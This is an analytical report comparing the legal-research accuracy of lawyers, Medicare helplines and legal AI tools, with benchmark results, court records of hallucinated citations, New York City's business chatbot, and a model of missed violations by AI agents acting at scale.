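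Researchers could use existing data to test how well an agent judges whether its search has missed a rule. The agent would search a state's whole code for each LaborBench rule and, whenever it found nothing, state the probability that it had missed one. Comparing those probabilities with the known answers would give an expected calibration error (ECE) for the search. Researchers would first need to correct the answer key for the provisions that the government lawyers overlooked. Otherwise, an agent that rightly doubted its search would appear to be wrong on those questions.

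## How well lawyers and agency helplines do

An AI system's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. The government lawyers behind LaborBench spent six months on their tables and still missed about one in six of the provisions they were looking for. Someone with a legal question is more likely to ask a lawyer who spends half an hour on it, or to ring the agency that runs the programme. Testers have measured how well both do, but only the lawyers answered the same questions as AI systems.

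### Lawyers against four AI products

The most direct comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith contributed 200 questions about US federal and state law, with reference answers and expected sources. A US law firm supplied lawyers with research experience, who had two weeks and could use any tool that did not rely on generative AI. They took about 23 minutes per question on average, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which searches the web by default, received the same questions in July 2025.

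Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers on three criteria, without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each answer, and a third checked every score of zero.

| Criterion | Marks | Weight | What earned full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 to 3 | 50% | Right in substance, with no misreading of the law and at most minor omissions |
| Authority | 0 to 3 | 40% | Cites the sources in the reference answer |
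| Form | 0 to 2 | 10% | Clear enough to send to a client at once |

The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and the products between 78% and 81%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products but scored 70% on authority, while they averaged 76%. Vals AI attributes the gap in authority to the legal products' own databases.

These figures are scores that give partial credit, not the share of questions answered correctly. An accurate, well-written answer with no citations scores 60%, while a wrong answer that cites the right sources can score as much as 50%. Similar accuracy scores can also come from different patterns of error. Lawyers who made one minor slip in every answer would score 67%, and lawyers who got 71% of the questions perfectly right and the rest completely wrong would score 71%. The real lawyers were probably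 closer to the first group, because they received fewer zeros than the AI products did. Their answers were often right but left out parts of the reference answer. Some of the products' zeros came from technical failures, such as Counsel Stack's blank answers to four questions, which an agent would at least notice.

Some of Vals AI's published figures are inconsistent. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. If the lawyers won the other 50, the products would lead by about 21 points on average, but their lead in the overall scores is between 5 and 9. The overall scores are safer to rely on because the 31-point average may compare the lawyers with the best of the four products on each question. That would overstate the products' advantage, since nobody knows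 in advance which product will do best.

### Where the lawyers did better

The lawyers outscored the AI products on four of the ten types of question. One question asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a purchase or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that "sponsor" and "broker" referred to the sale of securities, found section 25501.5 of the Corporations Code, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they thought the question was about real estate, missed the right provisions, or both. The question named the state but not the field of law, and an agent that searches the wrong field will miss the rule that forbids its act.

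When asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website, while the lawyers and the legal AI products found the answer.

On other questions, the lawyers left out part of the law. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations, they gave the definition in the statute and one court ruling but didn't explain the exceptions. They scored 18%. The AI products gave longer answers that covered the exceptions, and scored between 80% and 100%. A trade association relying on the lawyers' answer might have wrongly concluded that the Commission had no power over it.

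Everyone except ChatGPT did worse on questions about more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these 14 questions averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, but that estimate is uncertain. If scores on individual questions typically vary by about 30 points, the average of 14 questions could easily be off by 8.

One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was Colorado, Maryland and New York, with Colorado's law repealed from 1 July 2025. ChatGPT found the two laws still in force, but cited only an article. The legal AI products found some of the laws or none, and no product mentioned Colorado.

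The lawyers scored 55% on this question. An answer gets that score if it earns full marks for accuracy, none for authority and half for form. Other combinations are possible, but this one fits what Vals AI wrote about the study's only fifty-state survey, which appears to be the same question. Vals AI described the answers from the lawyers and ChatGPT as correct and complete but poorly sourced. If the marks did break down this way, 55% greatly understates how useful the lawyers' answer was to an agent that only needs to know which states have the rule.

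### How fair the comparison was

Each question gave the lawyers and the AI products an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question". Vals AI acknowledges that this may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. The instructions also removed part of the work of a legality check, because an agent has to work out for itself whether federal, state or city law applies. One instruction accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the right law, but the question didn't count towards the scores.

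The study does not include the products that most lawyers use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The rules let any vendor withdraw before publication, and vLex, a legal research company, withdrew its assistant, Vincent AI. A spokesperson told LawSites that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. If vendors are more likely to withdraw after a poor result, the published scores will be higher than those of legal AI products in general.

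Vals AI also discloses that at least one participating company is its customer. Blind grading reduces the risk of favouritism, but the graders could probably guess which answers came from people. In *Readme*, a commentary from the law firm Dentons, Hurlburt (2025) notes that the AI products' answers were two to three times as long as the lawyers'.

Length may also have affected the scores because graders checked each answer against the elements of a reference answer, which gave longer answers more chances to include them all. The grading by Magesh and colleagues favoured short answers, so the same answers could rank differently under the two methods.

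The lawyers also apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*. Hurlburt adds that the questions were probably relatively simple, since the lawyers spent less than half an hour on each. The 69% is thus a fair estimate of what a competent lawyer produces quickly on a routine question, but it is probably too low for a lawyer whose client's money depends on the answer.

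### A harder test in 2026

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, last updated in August 2026, is a harder test of newer systems. Practising lawyers wrote its 208 test questions and listed the elements a correct answer must contain, about nine per question on average. AI agents could search case law and the web for up to three hours before answering. Under the main score, an answer passes only if it contains every required element.

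Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 55% of the questions. The other 45% of its answers lacked at least one element that the lawyers considered essential. With partial credit, it earned 91% of the available points. If it had independently had a 91% chance of including each element, it would have passed only about 40% of the questions, so its omissions were probably concentrated in some of them, though this estimate is rough because the elements carry different weights. Vals AI uses the stricter pass rate because a mostly right answer may read as sound while omitting a critical point.

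Across all the models, the pass rate was 38% on questions about how regulations and agency guidance implement a statute, compared with 28% on the whole test. Claude Opus 5 passed 65% of the questions in administrative and regulatory law. Every model did worse, by an average of 11 points, on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions or the laws of different states. This supports the 2025 finding about multi-jurisdiction questions and is based on much more data.

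No lawyers answered these questions, so we can't tell from this test whether a person would score above or below 55%. A lawyer who wrote the short answers typical of the 2025 study would probably fail many questions by leaving out a required element. A language model graded the answers, and the only human figure comes from a check on that grading. Three experts used the list of required elements to grade a sample of answers, and on average each agreed with the majority 83.4% of the time. If each expert's own vote counted towards that majority, as the description suggests, one of the three disagreed with the other two on about half of the items. With three pass-or-fail votes, at most one person can be in the minority, and 3 × 16.6% is about 50%.

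AI's speed advantage is also smaller on hard questions. Claude Opus 5 took about 31 minutes and cost nearly $7 per question, while the lawyers in the 2025 study took about 23 minutes on simpler questions.

### Law students with and without AI

Researchers have also tested people working with AI tools, as lawyers now often do. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports what it calls the first randomised trial of its kind, in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

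A second trial compared two newer kinds of tool. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, assigned upper-level law students to work with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length but had no legal database, or with no AI. The 2025 working paper reported on 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each with six assignments. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version. (Clio now owns Vincent AI.)

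LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved the overall quality of students' work on four of the six assignments. The gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Most came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except on an assignment about a single document the students had been given, where o1-preview improved accuracy. Better writing is a doubtful benefit when accuracy doesn't improve, because readers may trust a well-written mistake more readily.

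The researchers also counted hallucinations in the finished work.

| Students worked with | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|
| No AI | 4 |
| Vincent AI | 3 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

vLex claimed in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent AI "hallucinates even less than human researchers", but a difference between three and four hallucinations can't support that claim. The release also quotes the study's conclusion that retrieval tools like Vincent AI do "reduce hallucinations". The published abstract by Schwarcz and colleagues makes the weaker claim that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations". Even the figure for o1-preview is uncertain. If the groups were the same size and each hallucination was equally likely to occur in either, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

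Hallucination rates were low in every group, at between 1% and 4% of about 250 pieces of work. This assumes that every student completed all six assignments and that no piece had more than one hallucination. Students could correct their work before handing it in, which doesn't happen when an agent acts without review. The rates are therefore not comparable with the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues measured in unedited answers to difficult questions. They also cover only false material, not the relevant rules that each group missed.

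LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) points to web search as the key difference between ChatGPT, which did well in the Vals AI study, and o1-preview, which produced 11 hallucinations without web access. ChatGPT also ran on newer models by July 2025, so search may not explain all of the improvement.

A third trial suggests that using AI doesn't necessarily weaken a person's judgement. The blog Midwest Frontier AI describes an experiment with about 100 second- and third-year law students, which University of Minnesota professors released in April 2026. Students who used AI early in the exercise did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Schwarcz. The students were working on legal reasoning rather than searching for rules, so the result gives little evidence about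 whether they would notice a rule that an AI had missed.

### Test calls to Medicare helplines

Many people with a question about a government rule ask the agency instead of a lawyer. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has extensive rules on how doctors must bill for each service. In the early 2000s, the contractors that processed doctors' claims ran 34 call centres to answer questions about the billing rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested these centres by calling them and asking questions whose answers it knew.

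GAO's *Medicare* (2004) gives the results of 300 calls. The auditors started with 18 frequently asked questions from the contractors' websites. Officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, objected to three. The auditors chose four of the remaining 15 and asked each 75 times. An answer counted as correct and complete only if it gave the doctor enough information to bill properly. CMS officials validated the grades.

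| Question | Correct and complete | Partly correct or incomplete | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing for a patient who moved between hospitals | 2 | 22 | 51 |
| Billing for treatment by therapy students | 5 | 32 | 38 |
| Billing for several operations on the same day | 1 | 36 | 38 |
| Billing for an office visit and a procedure on the same day | 4 | 35 | 36 |
| All calls | 12 (4%) | 125 (42%) | 163 (54%) |

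In an earlier test in 2002, 85% of the answers to 61 calls were incorrect or incomplete. The later result was worse, though the questions may have been harder.

The 4% applies only to policy questions. Most callers wanted to know whether a claim had gone through or whether a patient was eligible, which staff could look up. CMS estimated that about 500,000 of the more than 21 million inquiries in 2003 were about policy, and these are the ones that resemble a legality check.

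Some of the causes also appear in tests of AI systems. The information was scattered across websites, manuals and bulletins, and CMS made about 200 policy changes a year. When asked about therapy students, staff referred the auditors to 13 different sources, 12 of which were wrong or incomplete. The other source listed the auditors' exact question with only part of the answer. The rest was elsewhere in the same document, some of it under a different question. A person who read only the matching entry would have given a wrong answer and believed it was right. RAG systems fail in the same way when they retrieve the passage that most resembles the question and miss another passage that qualifies the answer.

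Staff also confused similar rules and left out exceptions. About 12% of the wrong answers on therapy students were based on a different policy, for services that one professional delegates to another. On the question about several operations, 56% of the staff gave the general rule, that Medicare pays in full for the first operation and less for the second, but left out when it pays in full for both. They gave the rule they knew best, much as a language model does when it has learned the common rule but not the exception.

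High staff turnover made matters worse. Up to 23% of the staff left their posts each year, and experienced people often moved to other jobs.

In July 2004, GAO separately tested 1-800-MEDICARE, the helpline for patients, by asking six common questions 70 times each. Government Executive's *Medicare help line needs improvement, GAO finds* (2004) reports that staff gave accurate and complete answers to 256 of the 420 calls, or 61%. They gave inaccurate answers to another 29%, and the auditors got no answer on the remaining calls. These staff had prepared scripts for common questions, unlike the staff who answered doctors' billing questions. The questions were probably also easier, so the scripts may explain only part of the difference between 61% and the billing staff's 4%.

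All of these figures are more than twenty years old, and CMS was already introducing new software at the time, so they don't measure how accurate government helplines are today. But they show that people whose job was to explain the rules, with the official documents at hand, could answer common questions wrong most of the time.

### What the agency's own checks missed

CMS's own quality checks had not revealed how poor the answers were. Contractors had to review only three of the more than 1,700 calls each employee answered every month. Most centres took calls from both patients and doctors, and these centres had to review only one doctor's call per employee. The reviewers' definition of accuracy was circular, because it counted an answer as accurate if the employee "gives an accurate response or referral". At 20 of the 34 centres, supervisors couldn't see which documents the employee had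 opened during the call.

CMS's inspections of the centres focused on procedure, such as how long callers had to wait. Officials told GAO that the inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge whether an answer was right. CMS inspected one centre's handling of doctors' calls in 2002 and none in 2003.

Training tests were also misleading. Staff on the patients' line had to score at least 90% on a written exam and answer two simulated calls in a row correctly before they took real ones. They still got only 61% of the auditors' questions right, and GAO concluded that the exam and simulations did not sufficiently measure whether staff were ready. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool had a similar gap, scoring about 90% in the company's own tests and 42% in outside tests. In both cases the organisation chose its own test questions, so the high scores may mean only that the tests were easier than the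 real work.

Caller surveys don't reliably measure accuracy either. In one survey, 24% of people who had called Medicare's helplines told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they hadn't received an answer or all the information they needed. But someone who received a confident wrong answer would usually have had no reason to complain, so auditors used questions whose answers they already knew.

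### Comparing people with machines

These scores can depend more on the grading standard than on whether a person or a machine answered. If GAO had counted true but incomplete answers as correct, as Magesh and colleagues did, the call centres' score would have risen from 4% to 46%, slightly above the Westlaw tool's 42%. Claude Opus 5's score rises from 55% to 91% when partial answers earn partial credit. Comparing a strict score for one side with a generous score for the other can therefore be misleading.

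Some vendors want to replace the reference answer with a lawyer's judgement of the finished work. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that this is a better standard because legal work rarely comes down to finding one answer. That is true of client memos, but without a reference answer, a reviewer may miss a rule that the work leaves out. A reviewer who didn't know that the Federal Trade Commission can regulate some nonprofit organisations might have approved the lawyers' answer that scored 18%.

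The studies also used different kinds of questions. GAO used four billing questions that doctors often asked, while Magesh and colleagues chose difficult points of law. Only the Vals AI study of 2025 gave lawyers and AI products the same questions and graded their answers the same way. On that evidence, AI products are at least as accurate as a lawyer working quickly on a routine question that names the jurisdiction. The study doesn't show how either would do on an obscure local rule.

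All of these tests also start with a legal question that someone has already thought to ask. A person about to put a food stall on a pavement may not realise that a rule could apply, and so would never ring the helpline. No study here measures how often lawyers, officials or members of the public recognise that an ordinary act needs checking. An agent's everyday acts should therefore perhaps be compared with those of a person who does no research, which is a much lower standard than a lawyer with access to Westlaw.

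The Vals AI study allowed no follow-up questions, and allowing them would probably change the results too. A lawyer who was unsure what "sponsor" meant could normally ask the client, and call centre staff could consult a specialist and ring the doctor back. An AI agent could also ask its owner.

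## Invented citations and missed rules in real use

People who use legal AI for real work, unlike researchers who test it, usually don't know the right answers in advance, so mistakes become public only when somebody notices them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, keeps the best-known record of these mistakes, a database of court decisions about material that AI invented.

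### The record of court filings

Charlotin began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels information from court documents.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on false material from AI, and discussed the AI use in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin uses his own judgement to include some decisions where the court did not confirm that anyone used AI. He does not try to track every fake citation.

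In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early example from June 2023, two lawyers with limited access to legal databases used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

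The database had 99 cases in May 2025, when Hiltzik (2025) wrote about it in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*. It had 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. About two thirds come from the United States.

People representing themselves account for about 60% of the American entries, and lawyers for nearly all the rest. A few concern judges' own orders. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, Pfefferkorn counted 160 cases involving people without lawyers and 114 involving lawyers in October 2025. A year later, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 and 587.

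Of the law firms and other offices in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, 90% were lawyers working alone or firms of up to 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove that lawyers in small practices make more of these mistakes than lawyers at large firms, because small practices make up much of the American legal profession. The 60% figure doesn't prove that people without lawyers are more careless either, because nobody knows how many of them use AI.

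The database is also a poor guide to which tools are safest. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers named a tool. About half of these mentioned ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw or Lexis. In *Farris*, a federal appeals court decision from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Demir mentions a similar case from October 2026, in which the person who wrote several filings had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that specialised legal tools appear more reliable than chatbots in the data. That may be true, but entry counts can't show it without figures on how many people use each tool.

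Nearly all the recorded errors concern a source that the filing cited. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a legal documents company, analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports about 1,500 invented cases in the database, compared with more than 30 instances of outdated advice and more than 15 of repealed laws.

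Neither breakdown separates statutes and regulations from court decisions, so the share of errors that concern legislation is unclear. It is probably small, because American lawyers argue mainly from cases and Curran and colleagues found that models rarely invent statutes. Charlotin records some examples, such as the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", which a Canadian tribunal found in November 2025 did not exist. But the database contains little evidence about the rules that an agent would need to find in a legality check.

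### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = N × r × d

N is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, r is the share of those that contain invented material, and d is the share of those filings whose inventions a court notices and discusses and Charlotin then finds. The database gives only the product, N × r × d. For example, 1,000 entries could come from 100,000 filings if 2% contained an invention and half of those reached the database, or from a million filings if 10% contained an invention and only 1% of those reached the database.

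There is some evidence that N is large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. Such estimates are hard to verify. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a different paper on AI in court filings for relying on AI-detection software, which it calls "a suspect research method". It also argues that the paper ignored other reasons why more people might sue without a lawyer, such as the state of the economy.

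The share of inventions that reach the database is also unknown, but it is probably well below 100%. Charlotin told Hiltzik, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." By June 2026 he had 74 cases from Australia, while Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes a research centre's separate database with 295. The centre counts a wider range of misuse, including real but irrelevant law and witness statements written by AI, and its figure may be more recent. Even so, a gap that large suggests that Charlotin's list lacks many Australian cases.

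His coverage of the United States is better because court information there is more accessible, but it is probably uneven. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the American cases at about 720 in federal courts and 340 in state courts. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts, so this split probably reflects which decisions are easy to search more than where people file invented citations.

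These unknowns also make the trend hard to interpret. Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was at 117 when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools. He doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, because he thinks there aren't many cases "all things considered".

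The decline may be real, but the figures for the latest quarters are likely to rise as he adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but it contained only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must have been for earlier periods. Courts also take weeks or months to rule on a filing.

Liu and colleagues are less optimistic. In a paper published in June 2026, before the decline was visible, they describe the number of filings with invented citations as growing steadily. They also found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document. The eight models they tested averaged about 11 per document. If each citation independently had GPT-5.1's 6.57% chance of being invented, a document with 11 citations would have a 53% chance of containing at least one invented citation. The true figure is probably lower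 because invented citations tend to cluster in the same documents, but a low error rate per citation can still leave many documents with a false one.

If people are using AI to write a large share of lawsuits, 2,334 cases worldwide is a small number. This could mean that most people correct their drafts before filing, or that most invented material goes unnoticed. Charlotin's conclusion depends on the first explanation, and his database can't show which is right.

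### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners understand the city's rules. Unlike court filings, which a judge and an opponent can check, the chatbot's answers went to users with nobody checking them.

Reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot in early 2024. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported the first wrong answers. The table lists three of them. The details about rental assistance come from Quartz.

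| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer can take a cut of workers' tips | This is illegal |
| Rental assistance | Landlords don't have to accept tenants who receive it | The city has banned discrimination over lawful sources of income since 2008, with some exceptions |
| Cash | A business can refuse it | A 2020 city law says otherwise |

The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. These rules aren't obscure, and the city's website explained the one on rental assistance. The reporters chose their questions, so their test shows that the chatbot made serious mistakes but not how often it made them.

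In each row of the table, the chatbot denied a rule that existed. These answers are hallucinations by Magesh and colleagues' definition because they contain false statements, but they affect a business owner the same way an omission would. Someone who is told that landlords don't have to accept rental assistance has no citation to look up and no reason to suspect that a city law requires them to. The reporters found the errors because, like the auditors who called Medicare's helplines, they could compare the answers with rules they had already looked up.

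The city left the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged its problems and that the website now told users not to treat its answers as legal advice. The city also improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer. By January 2026, users had to accept a warning that its answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete" before using it.

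A warning like this doesn't help much with missed rules. A café owner who reads that an answer may be incomplete would have to research the law to find out what is missing, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to do.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports. It is unknown how many businesses followed its advice in that time.

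### Why missed rules rarely come to light

False citations are found when someone checks them. In May 2026, a Louisiana federal judge reviewing a motion found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented by the lawyer. A law clerk had already caught other false quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and then filed the result without reading it.

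Software can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs and added 300 case summaries that older models had written. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, found 84% of the errors. Judging by its F1 score of 55%, only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong, so a person would still have to review the results. It averaged 15 steps per excerpt. It caught only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because page information was hard to get without a paid subscription.

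The five types of error in this test were invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed holdings. A checker can find each of these by comparing the text with a source, so a brief that left out the most important statute would pass if all its citations were accurate.

A missed rule usually comes to light when an authority enforces it, someone raises it in a dispute, or another person searches again. Enforcement often depends on a complaint or an inspection, so a shop that illegally refuses cash may not find out for years. Disputes are more likely to expose a missed rule, because each side benefits from pointing out law that the other has overlooked. But a court that noticed the omission would have no reason to mention AI, and Charlotin would not include the case without a finding that someone relied on hallucinated material.

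Missed rules are also harder to trace to AI. Liu and colleagues note that invented citations were rare before language models, so an invented case is good evidence that someone used one. Lawyers have always overlooked rules, and a missed statute looks like ordinary carelessness whatever tool the lawyer used. For 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Many courts probably inferred the use of AI from the invented material, which they couldn't do when a lawyer missed a rule.

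*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 Oregon case, shows how much readers depend on citations to detect unsupported statements of law. After the fake cases came to light, the lawyers deleted them but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up and did not accept it as a correction. Penalties and fees came to more than $110,000, the largest amount Vaquill found for an American lawyer. If the lawyers had left out the citations from the start, a reader would have had to research each point to discover it had no support.

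These differences bias incident records toward inventions. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 contain an invented citation and another 200 miss a rule. If people notice half of the inventions but only 2% of the missed rules, they will report ten inventions and four missed rules. Inventions would make up 71% of the reported incidents but only 9% of the faulty answers. Eliminating all the inventions would therefore cut reported incidents by 71% but leave 200 of the 220 faulty answers. The detection rates in this example are made up, and the real rates would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed.

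Proposed court rules have the same focus. Demir describes a proposal by the State Bar of California to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A proposal in Texas would have anyone who signs a filing declare that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Both are sensible responses to the cases that courts have seen, but they would cover only the authorities a filing cites, not the rules it misses.

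### Tools that don't invent citations

A company can largely prevent invented citations by having software look up every citation in its database before the user sees the answer. That check can't find a section that the search never returned, so LexisNexis's promise that its linked citations are free of hallucinations can be true even though Afane and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules in their test.

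Companies also make claims about completeness. Afane and colleagues quote Westlaw's promise of "comprehensive reports" with "current and thorough findings", and note that both companies say their survey tools reduce the risk of missing relevant provisions. Customers can test claims about citations by clicking a few links, but testing claims about completeness requires a full list of the rules, which is what they are paying the tool to produce.

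Afane and colleagues' study directly counts omissions in products that lawyers already use. One question was which states have self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The Department of Labor listed ten states, and STARA found five more, including Maryland and Vermont, which had active programmes.

Lexis+ AI found eight of the 15 states (six of the Department's ten and two of the other five). Nothing in its list showed that the remaining seven were missing.

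An owner therefore can't rely on complaints or fines to measure how often an agent misses rules. The owner could take a random sample of acts that the agent judged legal and have someone research them again by a different method. If the second search found no missed rules among 300 acts, the owner could be about 95% confident that the agent had missed a rule in no more than 1% of the acts it judged legal. That assumes the second search finds every missed rule. If it found only 80% of them, the limit would rise to about 1.25%. The method wouldn't detect rules that neither search could find.

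## From error per question to unlawful acts at scale

Most tests of legal AI count errors per question, but an agent's owner needs to know how many unlawful acts the agent will commit. A lawyer who asks a few questions a day and reads the sources can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable for software acting thousands of times without review. Simple algebra converts errors per question into unlawful acts, given how well the agent searches, how often its acts would break a rule, and whether it obeys the rules it finds.

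### The proposal that agents should follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their owners want them to, above all in government and other high-stakes work. They think the law should place duties directly on agents without giving them rights. They expect future agents to find the laws that apply, reason about them, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss the idea, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

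The proposal concerns agents that match human experts at any task done on a computer, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that early 2025 models were reliable enough. They cite LegalBench results in which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time.

O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws an agent should have to follow, since a duty to obey literally every law might be too burdensome. When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own judgement or predict how a court would rule. Prediction works poorly for rules that courts rarely consider. O'Keefe and colleagues have limits on the executive branch in mind, but many county permit requirements have the same problem.

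In their account, a law-following agent refrains from acts it believes would break the law. An agent that has missed a rule won't believe that an act breaks it, so it could meet this standard perfectly and still act unlawfully.

### Counting missed violations and false alarms

Suppose software makes an agent run a legality check before each of N acts. Let p be the share of those acts that would break a rule. Let r be the check's recall, here the share of unlawful acts it stops, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of lawful acts it stops.

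Without the check, the agent would commit Np unlawful acts. The check misses a share 1 − r of them, so

missed violations = N × p × (1 − r)

The other N(1 − p) acts are lawful, and the check wrongly stops a share f of these:

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × f

The check clears the violations it misses and the lawful acts it leaves alone. The chance that a cleared act is unlawful is therefore

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

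Afane and colleagues published recall scores (r) in their fifty-state study, but the false-alarm rates (f) have to be inferred from their counts. Their answer key implied "no" on about 992 of the 1,647 questions. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered "yes" to 596 of these (60%) and Lexis+ AI to 97 (10%). STARA, the Stanford system, answered "yes" to 181, but 135 of those answers turned out to be right. Removing the 135 from both counts leaves 46 false alarms in 857 questions, or 5%.

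The table applies these rates to 10,000 acts, of which 2% (200 acts) would break a rule.

| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate | Missed violations | False alarms | Chance that a cleared act is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 10% | 142 | 980 | 1.6% |
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 60% | 18 | 5,880 | 0.5% |
| STARA, corrected | 89% | 5% | 22 | 490 | 0.2% |

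These figures are illustrative. The 2% is an assumption, and the recall scores come from questions about unemployment insurance that named the rule to look for. Only STARA's score includes corrections for mistakes in the answer key. With its uncorrected scores, STARA would miss 26 violations and raise about 1,800 false alarms.

Westlaw's tool misses the fewest violations, but it stops about 6,100 of the 10,000 acts and only one in 33 of those is unlawful, so few owners would keep it switched on. Lexis+ AI interrupts the agent much less, but an act it clears is nearly as likely to be unlawful as an unchecked act. Only about one in four of STARA's flags is right, so the agent should read the flagged provision before giving up on the act.

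The results also depend heavily on p. If only 0.2% of acts were unlawful, STARA would miss two violations but raise about 500 false alarms. If 10% were unlawful, it would miss 110 violations. An agent that hires staff in thirty states probably has a much higher p than one that books meeting rooms.

The formula also gives the recall an owner needs. If p is 2%, the agent needs a recall of at least 99.5% to keep the expected number of missed violations to one or fewer in 10,000 acts. With a recall of 89% and the same p, the chance that the agent has committed an unlawful act passes 50% after about 315 acts, if the misses are independent.

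### Several rules and repeated mistakes

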